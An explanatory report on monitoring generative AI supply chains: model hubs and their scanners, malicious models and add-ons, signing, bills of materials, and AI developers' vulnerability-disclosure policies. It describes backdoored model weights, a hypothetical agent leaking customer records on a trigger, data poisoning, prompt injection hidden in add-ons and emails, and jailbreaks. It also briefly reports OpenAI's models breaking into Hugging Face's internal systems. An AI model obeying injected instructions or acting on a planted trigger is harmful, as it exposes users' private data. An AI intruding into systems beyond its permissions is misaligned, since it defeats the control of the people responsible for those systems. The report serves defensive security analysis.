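# Who monitors the security of generative AI: developers, public bodies and independent researchers

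## What is a generative AI supply chain, and what does monitoring it involve?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other material on request; chatbots are its most familiar form. Few companies build such a product alone. The AI supply chain is everything from outside the company that goes into the product: training data from the web and data suppliers, models that other companies trained, free software libraries, and add-ons and computing services that others run. A company can download a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, stored in files, that determine what the model does) or rent a model hosted by someone else. Monitoring the chain means watching these parts for tampering and flaws, and reporting problems to someone who can fix them. As of December 2026, no single organization does this for the whole chain.

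Governments describe the chain in much the same way. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* lists data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued this non-binding guidance in March 2026 jointly with agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

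### One product, traced back through its parts

Suppose a small company wants an agent (a model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer) to handle customer service. It goes to a model hub, a website where people publish and download models and datasets, and picks an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. The model has been fine-tuned, which means somebody trained an existing model further, in this case on customer-service conversations. The company gives the agent access to its customer records, tests it for a few weeks and puts it on its website. But the model's weights contain a backdoor, so it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in something it reads. One day the agent reads the trigger and sends customer records to a stranger.

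Working backwards, the nearest part is the hosted model service, since the company has no suitable machines and pays another firm to run the model. That firm controls the servers, usually sharing the settings with its customer. Failures here tend to be mundane. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes *Securing the AI Agent* (2026)

A server left without a login lets an attacker run up computing bills, steal the model or tamper with it. The agent also relies on add-ons, small packages that let it look up an order or send an email. Their authors control them, along with whoever runs the registry that distributes them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a demonstration in which one malicious registry entry could spread to every agent that installs from the registry automatically.

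The supply chain also includes the download itself. Hugging Face, the largest hub, decides what stays on its site under its own content policy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, notes that questions about how it applies that policy have intensified since Nvidia bought the company. One obvious way a hub can fail is by hosting an impostor model. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security vendor AISLE, describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which somebody uploaded a model that had been altered to give false information but looked just like the real one.

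To use the download, the company needs a loading library, which reads the weights into memory. The library's maintainers control its code. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three vulnerabilities in one of Hugging Face's own libraries that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The file format also affects security, and whoever saves the model chooses it. Some formats hold only numbers, but Python's pickle format can also hold instructions that run when the file opens, so a malicious file can take over a computer before the model produces any output.

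The backdoor in the example is in the fine-tuned copy, which belongs to whoever trained it, possibly someone known only by an account name. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter, a small file of extra weights, can alter a model's behavior without any change to the original weights. The original developer controls the base model from which the copy was made, and a flaw there can pass to every model derived from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counts 146 derivatives of a single IBM model, many of them from outside developers.

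The last component is the training data. Web publishers and data suppliers control the sources, while the base model's developer and each later fine-tuner choose what to use from them. An attacker who adds poisoned documents to the data can plant a backdoor without access to the model. AISLE cites work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 documents were enough. The small company can rarely check the data its model was trained on. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes an earlier study, which found that only 14% of 159,000 Hugging Face models disclosed their training datasets.

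### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

Specialists describe things that go wrong as flaws, incidents, hazards or vulnerabilities, but they don't always use these words in the same sense. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines *flaw* most broadly, as any condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety or security policy. An *incident* is a real-world event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper defines *hazard* and *vulnerability* identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, because safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second.

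A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to breach security, while a hazard can do damage without an attacker. In the example, the backdoor is a flaw and a vulnerability from the day the model is uploaded, before the company has heard of it. The company then creates a hazard by letting the agent read every customer's record when it needs only the record of the customer it is serving. This would be a hazard even if the weights had no backdoor, because the agent could mistakenly give out another customer's address. A thief could also exploit this access, which makes it a vulnerability too. A tendency to answer rude customers rudely is a flaw if company policy forbids it, but it isn't a vulnerability, because a thief couldn't use it. The incident begins only when the agent receives the trigger and customer records leave the company.

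Whether a failure counts as an incident depends on the definition used, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Suppose the backdoor's trigger arrives while the customer database is offline, so no records are lost. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near-harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Laws define even narrower classes of incident. Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count a failure that recurs across deployments. If forty companies downloaded the same backdoored model and ten of them lost records, that could be one incident or ten.

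### Six tasks and three groups

"Monitoring" covers six different jobs:

1. Inspecting is examining a part for tampering or flaws. The hub could scan the file; the company could test the agent.
2. Receiving reports means having an address, and staff behind it, for someone who finds the backdoor.
3. Recording puts the finding in a lasting list that others can search, such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each recorded software vulnerability an identifier, though not every AI flaw qualifies.
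4. Coordinating is telling everyone with an affected copy, and agreeing on when to publish.
5. Compelling is using legal power to demand information, a fix or a withdrawal.
6. Auditing is an independent party's examination of whether a developer's practices meet a stated standard. It looks at how the developer works, where inspection looks at the part.

Doing one of these well does little for the others. A hub can spot a bad file but have no way to reach the people who downloaded it last month. Inspection itself is incomplete. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current evaluations concentrate on base models or finished applications and miss the components in between and how they interact. The fine-tuned copy in the example is one of those components. On coordination, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and concluded that recipients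 rarely pass reports on, so a researcher who finds a flaw in several products has to notify each supplier separately.

Experts seem to think the later tasks matter. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank what AI security most needs. Sharing information about incidents came second in importance, and protocols for auditing came seventh. The auditing result calls for some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits, as the paper discloses, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews.

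Three groups do most of this work, and each sees a different part of the chain.

Developers and hosts have the closest view, but neither sees much beyond its own systems. A developer knows what went into its own training run, and a hosting company can log the requests that reach its servers. Once the small company has downloaded the weights, the person who trained them cannot see what the agent does. Automated monitors also miss incidents within the systems they cover. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

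Public bodies can observe many companies, and some can demand answers, but they depend heavily on what others tell them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, regulators' market surveillance and public incident databases rely mainly on media reports and public disclosures. If the small company never notices a leak, or doesn't disclose it, the leak may not reach regulators or the databases.

Independent researchers can examine anything public, sometimes on a large scale. One researcher checked 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones, as a Russian technology site reported in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). With a hosted model, researchers can usually only send inputs and study the outputs. They cannot see server logs, private training data or the customer records behind an agent, so they might find a backdoor without learning whom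 it harmed.

### Why responsibility is hard to assign

In ordinary software, an investigator can often find the faulty lines of code, see who maintains them and ask for a corrected version. Each of these steps is harder with a generative AI model, although both kinds of product have long supply chains and makers who argue about blame.

Many organizations can alter a single model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) represents the chain as a network and gives an example of one product that draws on at least four participants, not counting suppliers of computing power or earlier datasets. Participants tend to accept responsibility only for the components they directly control, a pattern that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) connects with the "many hands" problem. Sometimes they can't do much more, because each can see only part of the chain. *Position is Power* (2025) calls this limit the "accountability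 horizon" and observes that each organization can add its own hidden instructions to a model, often without the others knowing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a participant may not know it has created a risk. In the example, the base developer, the fine-tuner, the hub, the hosting firm and the small company could each say, with some truth, that someone else took the decisive step.

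The law has started to divide up this responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two European measures. The EU AI Act gives a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system the legal status and duties of that system's provider. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software components liable without proof of fault. Both are already law, but the AI Act's rule would probably not cover an ordinary customer-service agent, which is unlikely to count as high-risk. Liability for a component is also of little use if nobody can identify who uploaded it.

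It can also be hard to show that a flaw exists, because a model's behavior is probabilistic. The same request can produce different answers, so a supplier who repeats a reporter's test once may see nothing wrong. If a failure appears in one conversation in a thousand, 200 test conversations will miss it about 82% of the time. More testing helps find such failures, but it helps much less with a backdoor, which may activate almost every time its trigger appears and never otherwise. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a backdoor may go undetected if testers never happen on the trigger.

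Retraining is also a poor substitute for a patch. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, predicted in an early study that fixes for machine-learning systems would often close a vulnerability only partly and would either cost money or reduce performance, shifting more of the burden from vendors to users. The newer evidence is mixed. In 115 experiments by Huang and colleagues, one round of defensive retraining erased about 56% of the planted backdoors, and a further step removed nearly all the rest. However, the experiments used one fairly small model, and traces of the trigger remained detectable inside it after the harmful behavior had stopped. A company that doesn't know the trigger would also struggle to confirm that these steps had worked.

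When a model is fixed, the fix also has to reach the copies made from it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 22.1% of them named in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The figure overstates the danger somewhat, because a reference doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and the most-referenced one is a Hugging Face test file. But the most widely used of the others, a small model for judging the tone of a text, appeared in 449 code repositories and had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. None of the recurring code patterns that the researchers extracted included a check of where a model came from. The warning stayed on the original model's page, which a developer using a descendant would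 have had little reason to visit.

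## Who checks the models and add-ons that people download?

Automatic scanners do most of the checking before someone downloads a model. A scanner is a program that searches files for signs of malicious code, and the largest hub runs several of them on what people upload. They are reasonably good at finding code hidden in a model file but poor at finding harmful behavior trained into the weights, and their warnings don't help people who never see them. Hubs scan voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to accept and handle notices about illegal content, but it imposes no general duty to look for it.

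### Why opening a model file can run code

To share a trained model, its maker has to save the weights in a file, along with some description of how they fit together. Opening the file rebuilds the model, and the risk of doing so depends mostly on the file's format.

The best-known risk comes from Python's pickle format, which the PyTorch library has traditionally used to save models. The computer rebuilds a saved model by following instructions in the file. Some instructions can run any function from any library on the machine, because complicated objects sometimes need a function to rebuild them. The format doesn't distinguish the functions a model needs from functions that delete files or contact a stranger's server. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked functions outside an approved list. Older installations lack this default, and users can switch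 it off.

Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to eliminate the problem. A safetensors file starts with a short header that gives each block of weights' name, shape, number type and position in the file. The rest of the file is numbers. A program loads the file by reading the header and copying the numbers into memory, without running any code from the file.

This makes the weights file safe to open, but the model may still be unsafe to use. Repositories usually contain other files, and a script stored with the weights can execute any code once the user runs it. The loading library can also have flaws, as the three Diffusers vulnerabilities showed. And a safetensors file can contain the weights of a backdoored model.

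Other formats fall between pickle and safetensors in safety. JFrog (2025), a software security company, warns that TensorFlow models can run code when they load or when they make a prediction. It says some files in GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, can run code during prediction. It also describes "architectural backdoors" in ONNX, a format with a safer reputation. These are extra branches in a model's structure that take over when the model receives a particular input.

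Scanners can detect some architectural backdoors because the file spells out the model's structure, so a branch that doesn't belong can be noticed. They can also list the functions that a pickle file would call, without calling them, and compare files with known malware. A backdoor trained into the weights is harder to find because it is stored in the same billions of numbers that make the model useful, and nobody has a list of malicious values to compare them with. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by a Microsoft team, describes a method that searches a model for signs of a hidden trigger, partly by getting the model to reveal pieces of the data that planted it. The method needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it would probably miss subtler backdoors.

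### What Hugging Face checks, and what a warning does

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time someone changes the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a page of its documentation. It also uses picklescan, an open-source tool built with Microsoft that looks for dangerous function calls in pickle files. On top of these it displays the results of outside companies:

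- Protect AI has scanned models on the hub since October 2024. Its product, Guardian, covers pickle, Keras and several other formats.
- JFrog joined in March 2025. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains the attraction: code inside model weights "is not always malicious", and JFrog's scanner tries to work out what the code would do.
- VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google, joined in October 2025. Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, put the coverage at more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories.

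These companies benefit from the arrangement. Protect AI and JFrog sell scanners to businesses, and a label on the world's largest hub is good advertising. VirusTotal (2025) expected the collaboration to widen its research into threats against AI models. Hugging Face chooses who takes part, and uses its *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI to invite other firms to apply by email.

When a scanner flags a file, Hugging Face marks it with a badge, warns visitors to the repository, and advises the owner to remove it. If the owner does, the repository appears safe again. This leaves the first decision to the person who uploaded the file, who may be the attacker. Hugging Face can disable the repository, but its scanning documentation sets no deadline and defines no result that triggers automatic removal.

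A new file can also appear on the site without a badge, either because the scan, which can take a few minutes, hasn't finished or because it failed. A missing badge therefore doesn't mean that a file is clean.

Many developers also never visit the page. They write the model's name into a program, which downloads the files directly. In an early study of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI complained that Hugging Face gave no warning to people who downloaded this way. That complaint may still apply, because the warning that Hugging Face now documents is still a message on a web page. The study also found 3,354 models that could run code, of which Hugging Face's scans at the time had not marked 1,347, or about 40%, as "unsafe". Hugging Face has added three outside scanners since then, so that figure is out of date.

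Companies can pay to have dangerous downloads blocked rather than just flagged. Protect AI offers automatic blocking to Guardian's customers, and JFrog sells a service that sits between a company and the hub and blocks models rated high-risk. Without such a service, the small company in the earlier example would depend on someone checking for the free warning.

### How many flagged models are attacks?

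The most widely repeated figures on unsafe models come from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, which covers the first six months of the company's work with Hugging Face. By April 1, 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models.

The 352,000 figure counts issues, not dangerous models, and the average flagged model had almost seven. Comparing the 51,700 flagged models with the number of repositories gives a little under 4%. This is fairer than comparing them with the 4.47 million versions, because one model can have many versions.

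The more important problem is how broadly Protect AI defines an issue. Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. A model that uses custom code for a good reason therefore counts as an issue, just like one that steals passwords. That rule is defensible for a bank deciding what to let onto its network, but it doesn't measure the number of attacks, and Protect AI doesn't claim to have found 51,700 of them.

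In March 2025, JFrog examined the models on the hub that scanners had marked "unsafe" because of their pickle files, and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. A frequent cause of the warnings was getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions, but legitimate machine-learning libraries also use it when they rebuild a model. One of the flagged files was a test file labelled in its name as benign, with a note that any detection was a false positive.

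JFrog found a similar problem among TensorFlow models. These can contain a Lambda layer, where the model's maker can put Python code. Scanners marked models with such a layer as "suspicious" whatever the code did. More than 28,000 models had the label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog worries that people will learn to ignore the label, which seems right, since it does little to help them tell a harmless model from a malicious one.

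Scanners also missed threats. One model they had passed as safe contained an instruction to fetch and load a second model, which held the malicious code. Another ran a command on the user's computer, but scanners labelled it only "suspicious". JFrog says this model showed clear malicious intent, although the command only opened the Windows calculator. Security researchers traditionally open the calculator to prove that they could have run something worse, so this may well have been a demonstration.

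An earlier JFrog search found about 100 worrying models, roughly a fifth of which could open a connection that let an outsider control the machine. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary of that work, notes JFrog's caveat that other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models, so even a file that does attack the computer isn't proof that an attacker uploaded it.

Nobody seems to have a good count of real attacks. JFrog's 96% can't simply be applied to Protect AI's 51,700 models because the two companies counted different things. JFrog also has a reason to make other scanners look prone to false alarms, and Protect AI has a reason to publish a large total. The hub-wide search found only five malicious repositories, but it took place later, after removals, and may have used a much narrower test. The evidence suggests that malicious models are rare compared with warnings,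 but it doesn't show how many victims one malicious model can reach.

### A fake release from OpenAI

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Soon afterwards, an account named Open-OSS published a copycat on Hugging Face, with a description copied almost word for word from OpenAI's. The instructions were to download the repository and run a script, which on Windows fetched and started an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords and similar data.

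HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI, identified the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository as malicious on May 7, 2026. Hugging Face scans every file on its site, but Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that it took the repository down after HiddenLayer alerted it. By then, the repository had reached first place on the site's trending list in less than 18 hours, so the detection was quick by the standards of computer security.

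The figure of 244,000 downloads got more attention than it deserves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) puts the total at over 200,000, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes the firm's view that the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated". heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* adds that the 667 likes came largely from automated accounts. A download also did no harm unless the user ran the script on a Windows machine, so the number of infected computers could be a tiny fraction of the download count.

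The inflation is also worrying because popularity is one of the few signals an ordinary user has for judging an unknown account, and the attackers manufactured it in less than a day. The file format offered no protection either, because the dangerous part was a script named loader.py. The script retrieved the malware from elsewhere, according to The Hacker News (2026), so a scanner that inspected only the repository's files would have checked the script but not the program it installed.

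### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

ClawHub is a registry of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer. A skill consists mostly of written instructions for doing a task, sometimes with code attached. When the registry opened, almost anyone with a GitHub account could publish a skill.

Koi Security, which sells tools for vetting browser extensions, add-ons and similar software, checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported on February 1, 2026 that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. That is a far higher share than anyone has found on a model hub. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign that had begun in late January. Many posed as useful tools and told users to first install a "prerequisite" that stole passwords.

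ClawHub's operators responded by letting signed-in users report skills and hiding any skill that more than three people had reported. About a week after Koi's announcement, they added VirusTotal scanning. ClawHub now blocks downloads of skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious and puts a warning on those it flags as suspicious. This is stricter than the message on a Hugging Face page.

Skills are in one way harder to check than model files, because a malicious skill needs no malicious code. It can contain a plain English instruction for the agent to send a file somewhere, and a malware database is of little use against that. This is a form of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model acts against its user's wishes. VirusTotal has a tool that uses language models to explain what code does, which should catch some cases, but OpenClaw's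 maintainers cautioned that scanning would miss some hidden instructions.

### Re-registered model names

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a weakness in how people refer to models. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name followed by its model name. If the owner deleted the account, a stranger could register the old account name and upload different files under the old model name. Any program that still downloaded the model by name would get the stranger's version.

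In September 2025 Unit 42 published a demonstration of an attack on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered catalogs of models drawn from Hugging Face, and both catalogs contained models whose original authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of the abandoned account names, uploaded altered models under them and deployed those models from the catalogs, which gave them access to the computing environment where the models ran. They also found abandoned account names in many open-source projects.

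Unit 42 notified Google in February 2025, and Google began scanning daily for abandoned models so that customers couldn't deploy them. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face. This case has no time to detection because the researchers carried out the substitution themselves. It is harder to know whether anyone else had done it earlier, and an attacker who did would have left little for a customer to notice.

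Developers can avoid this attack by requesting one exact version, identified by a code that changes if the files change, or by keeping a private copy. Most of the danger comes from developers habitually trusting a name. Cloud catalogs reinforce this habit, since customers may reasonably assume that Google or Microsoft has checked what it lists.

An outside security company with something to sell made each of these discoveries. Palo Alto Networks has an unusually large share of this business. It bought Protect AI in 2025 and announced in February 2026 that it would buy Koi. Its *Reporting New Threats* now presents Protect AI's community of more than 16,000 bug hunters, and the partnership with Hugging Face, as part of a product that requires a paid license. The malicious files did exist, and the hosts acted on the reports. But these firms choose what to look for, and they may give less attention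 to problems that wouldn't help them sell a product.

### Signatures and lists of parts

Scanning checks whether a file looks dangerous, while model signing lets people verify who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and then signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The person who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, and the check fails if any hash differs.

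In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a common tool for signing models. Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer were among those who worked on it. The tool can use an existing key or a service called Sigstore, which ties a signature to an identity such as an email address and records it in a public log. The publisher signs the model, but no central authority verifies the signature for everyone, so the downloader or the hub has to check it and know whose signature to expect.

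Signing would have helped most with the re-registered names, because a stranger can take over an abandoned account name but can't produce the original author's signature. It would also help if somebody altered files on the hub itself. That possibility became less remote in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face*. Signing would have done much less against the fake OpenAI release, because the attackers could have truthfully signed their repository as Open-OSS, and only a user who insisted on OpenAI's signature would have noticed. A valid signature also doesn't rule out a backdoor, since the person who planted it may have signed the model.

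Signing is not widely used. Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalog, and Hugging Face lets people sign the changes they make to a repository. But Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) compared four software registries, including Hugging Face, and found that signing was common only on Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires it. They also found that registry rules did much more to increase signing than news of attacks, which had little effect. Hugging Face doesn't require signatures.

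An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. It is modeled on the software bill of materials that companies already use for code, and can name the base model, the training datasets, the software libraries and their licenses. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established standards for software bills of materials, added fields for AI in 2023 and 2024.

The supplier normally writes the list, so it proves only what the supplier declared. A buyer can check that a listed file matches its hash, but not whether the supplier left out a dataset. No independent body routinely checks for such omissions either. Signing the list helps a little, since it shows who made the declaration and that nobody edited it afterwards.

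Even an incomplete bill of materials would help when researchers find a flaw in a base model, because a company with good records can search them for that model in minutes. Without such records, the warning may never reach people using models derived from the flawed one, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Tools can draft a bill of materials from a model's description page, but they can't recover information the author left out, which often includes the training data.

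As of December 2026, publishing a signature or an AI bill of materials is voluntary for most model makers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is already law and is due to require software bills of materials for many digital products from December 2027. These must cover at least a product's main software components, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a list of training data. The duty falls on manufacturers, so it mostly won't apply to hobbyists who upload fine-tuned models for free.

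### What Nvidia's purchase would change

Hugging Face has a lot of discretion. It picks the scanners, decides how to display their results and can disable a repository. It may soon do this as part of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, which also publishes its own models.

Nvidia confirmed on September 3, 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, but the purchase has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that the deal still needed regulatory clearance and that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia gain control of a basic distribution point for AI and use it to harm rivals, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase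 of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. He also described Nvidia as the hub's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Hugging Face would therefore decide whether to put warnings on or remove models from both its owner and its owner's competitors.

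Huang's promises concern access and hardware. He expected Nvidia to help improve safety on the platform, but he made no commitment about how Hugging Face would handle a disputed warning, or who would rule on a complaint against one of Nvidia's own models. This gap matters more because the warnings are so unreliable. If most labels are wrong, somebody has to decide which to take seriously, and a biased decision would be hard to tell from an ordinary one. A slow response to a report about an Nvidia model would be much harder to notice than the removal of a rival's model, which would cause an uproar. Hugging Face may also receive early reports of flaws in rivals' models, and the announcement does not specify whether Nvidia's model teams could see them.

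There are reasons to expect Nvidia to run the hub fairly. It sells chips to people who run open-weight models, so it profits when the hub is popular and trusted, whoever made the models. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says he will run it as an independent, neutral platform inside Nvidia. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the previous year and had called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Outside scanners would also make favoritism riskier, as long as they stay on the hub and can publish their findings freely.

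But promises can depend on who is in charge. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), from Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks corporate pledges, reports that three of Nvidia's four promises on openness appear in a regulatory filing, while the fourth, not to require Nvidia's chips, rests on Huang's word. After Huang resigned as chief executive in November, Mint asked in *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* whether the company would keep to his strategy. He was back in the job on December 1. Before the sale closes, Hugging Face could adopt a written rule for handling security complaints, with a public record of each removal and the reason for it. Such a rule would be less exposed to changes in leadership.

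## What happens when an outsider reports a flaw to an AI developer?

The developer decides whether to accept the report, how serious the flaw is, what to pay and, in many cases, when the reporter may talk about it. The largest developers take reports of ordinary security holes and often pay for them. They are much less consistent in handling reports about a model's behavior. Someone who finds a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, may have nowhere obvious to send it.

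Long before chatbots existed, software companies and researchers settled on a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the supplier first, allows time for a fix and then publishes. AI developers have adopted parts of this voluntarily. As of December 2026, no general US federal law requires them to run a reporting channel for outside researchers. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require the manufacturers it covers to have a disclosure policy, but it contains no specific rule on jailbreaks.

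### Finding the right address

Suppose a researcher is testing an AI assistant that reads email. She discovers that an invisible line in a message can make the assistant forward the user's private emails to a stranger. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and she wants the company to fix the flaw before a criminal finds it.

An outsider would probably start with security.txt, a small file that many companies keep in a standard place on their websites to tell researchers where to send reports. Anthropic's file directs people to a form on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for other companies. In April 2025, OpenAI's file listed an email address and Bugcrowd, a rival platform.

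At many companies, an outsider would find no channel for reporting a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for one at 264 companies taken from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They checked security.txt files, the main bounty platforms, search engines and each company's own website, and found no channel at 96 companies (36%). They may have missed a few, and two of the companies may have shut down, but a researcher with one flaw to report would probably give up sooner than they did.

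Most of the remaining companies (40% of the whole sample) ran a bug bounty, a program that pays for valid reports. Another 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies offered only an email address or something similar. Companies that build models were the least likely to have no reporting channel, at 8%. Data science and machine-learning platforms were the most likely, at 68%, although attackers may find those products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

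Even a company with a reporting channel may be the wrong one to tell. The maker of the email assistant may rent its model from a larger developer, and the flaw could lie in the application, the model or the way the two interact. The researcher often can't tell which model the application uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they depend on, so that researchers can report the flaw to the developer themselves.

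Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, researchers who find a flaw in several AI services should report it separately to each. The policy excludes systems that suppliers and contractors control, even those under an Anthropic web domain. It also excludes dependency hijacking, where an attacker takes over a software package that a product relies on. Anthropic can make exceptions, but by default the policy covers the company's own systems much better than its supply chain.

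### Does the flaw count?

Each program has a scope, a list of the products and types of flaw it covers. Only 48 of the 264 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI in their policies at all. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or excluded particular types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
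| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Supply-chain flaws | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that addressed it (71%), and jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11 (27%). If two more of those 11 policies had accepted jailbreaks, the second figure would have been 45%.

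The same researchers presented a later version, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The headline results stayed the same, but a few smaller figures changed, such as the acceptance rate for hallucinations, which fell from 17% to 14%. The first abstract counted all the real incidents and academic papers the researchers had collected (1,130 and 359), while the new one counts only those they used for comparison (320 and 260).

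Companies seem most comfortable with AI flaws that resemble familiar software flaws. If an email assistant leaks private messages, it hardly matters to the victim whether the attacker used a prompt or a conventional bug. Companies give several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI has argued that problems with model behavior are rarely separate bugs it can fix directly, and Meta excludes issues that its staff can't reproduce consistently.

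Google's first argument is fair when a user coaxes a chatbot into insulting him, but much weaker when the chatbot helps him make a weapon, because that endangers people outside the session. The difficulty of fixing a flaw completely is a better reason for not promising a bounty than for not wanting reports. A developer could accept a report, reduce the problem and admit that it hasn't eliminated it.

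Policies are also less likely to cover the kinds of failures that reach the news. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to the companies, but only about 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The comparison is biased, though, because companies can fix a technical vulnerability without the press hearing of it.

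The researchers also sorted the companies by their general attitude:

- They called 46 proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29 simply added AI to their ordinary policy, and eight sent AI issues to a separate contact without offering a reward.
- They called 115 silent, because these companies accepted reports but their policies didn't address AI.
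- They called 103 restrictive, but 96 of these were the companies with no channel. Only seven had a channel and refused AI reports.

The last group therefore consists mostly of companies that have set nothing up, perhaps because they are young and have few security staff. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Of the companies that didn't mention AI, 49 used bounty platforms whose forms offered a category for AI flaws. A researcher could send a report that way, but she wouldn't know beforehand whether the company would accept it.

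### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared

All three companies separate security problems from problems with model behavior. A security problem usually means that an attacker gets into something, and a behavior problem that the model says or does something it shouldn't. The researcher's email attack involves both, so it is a good test of how well the separation works.

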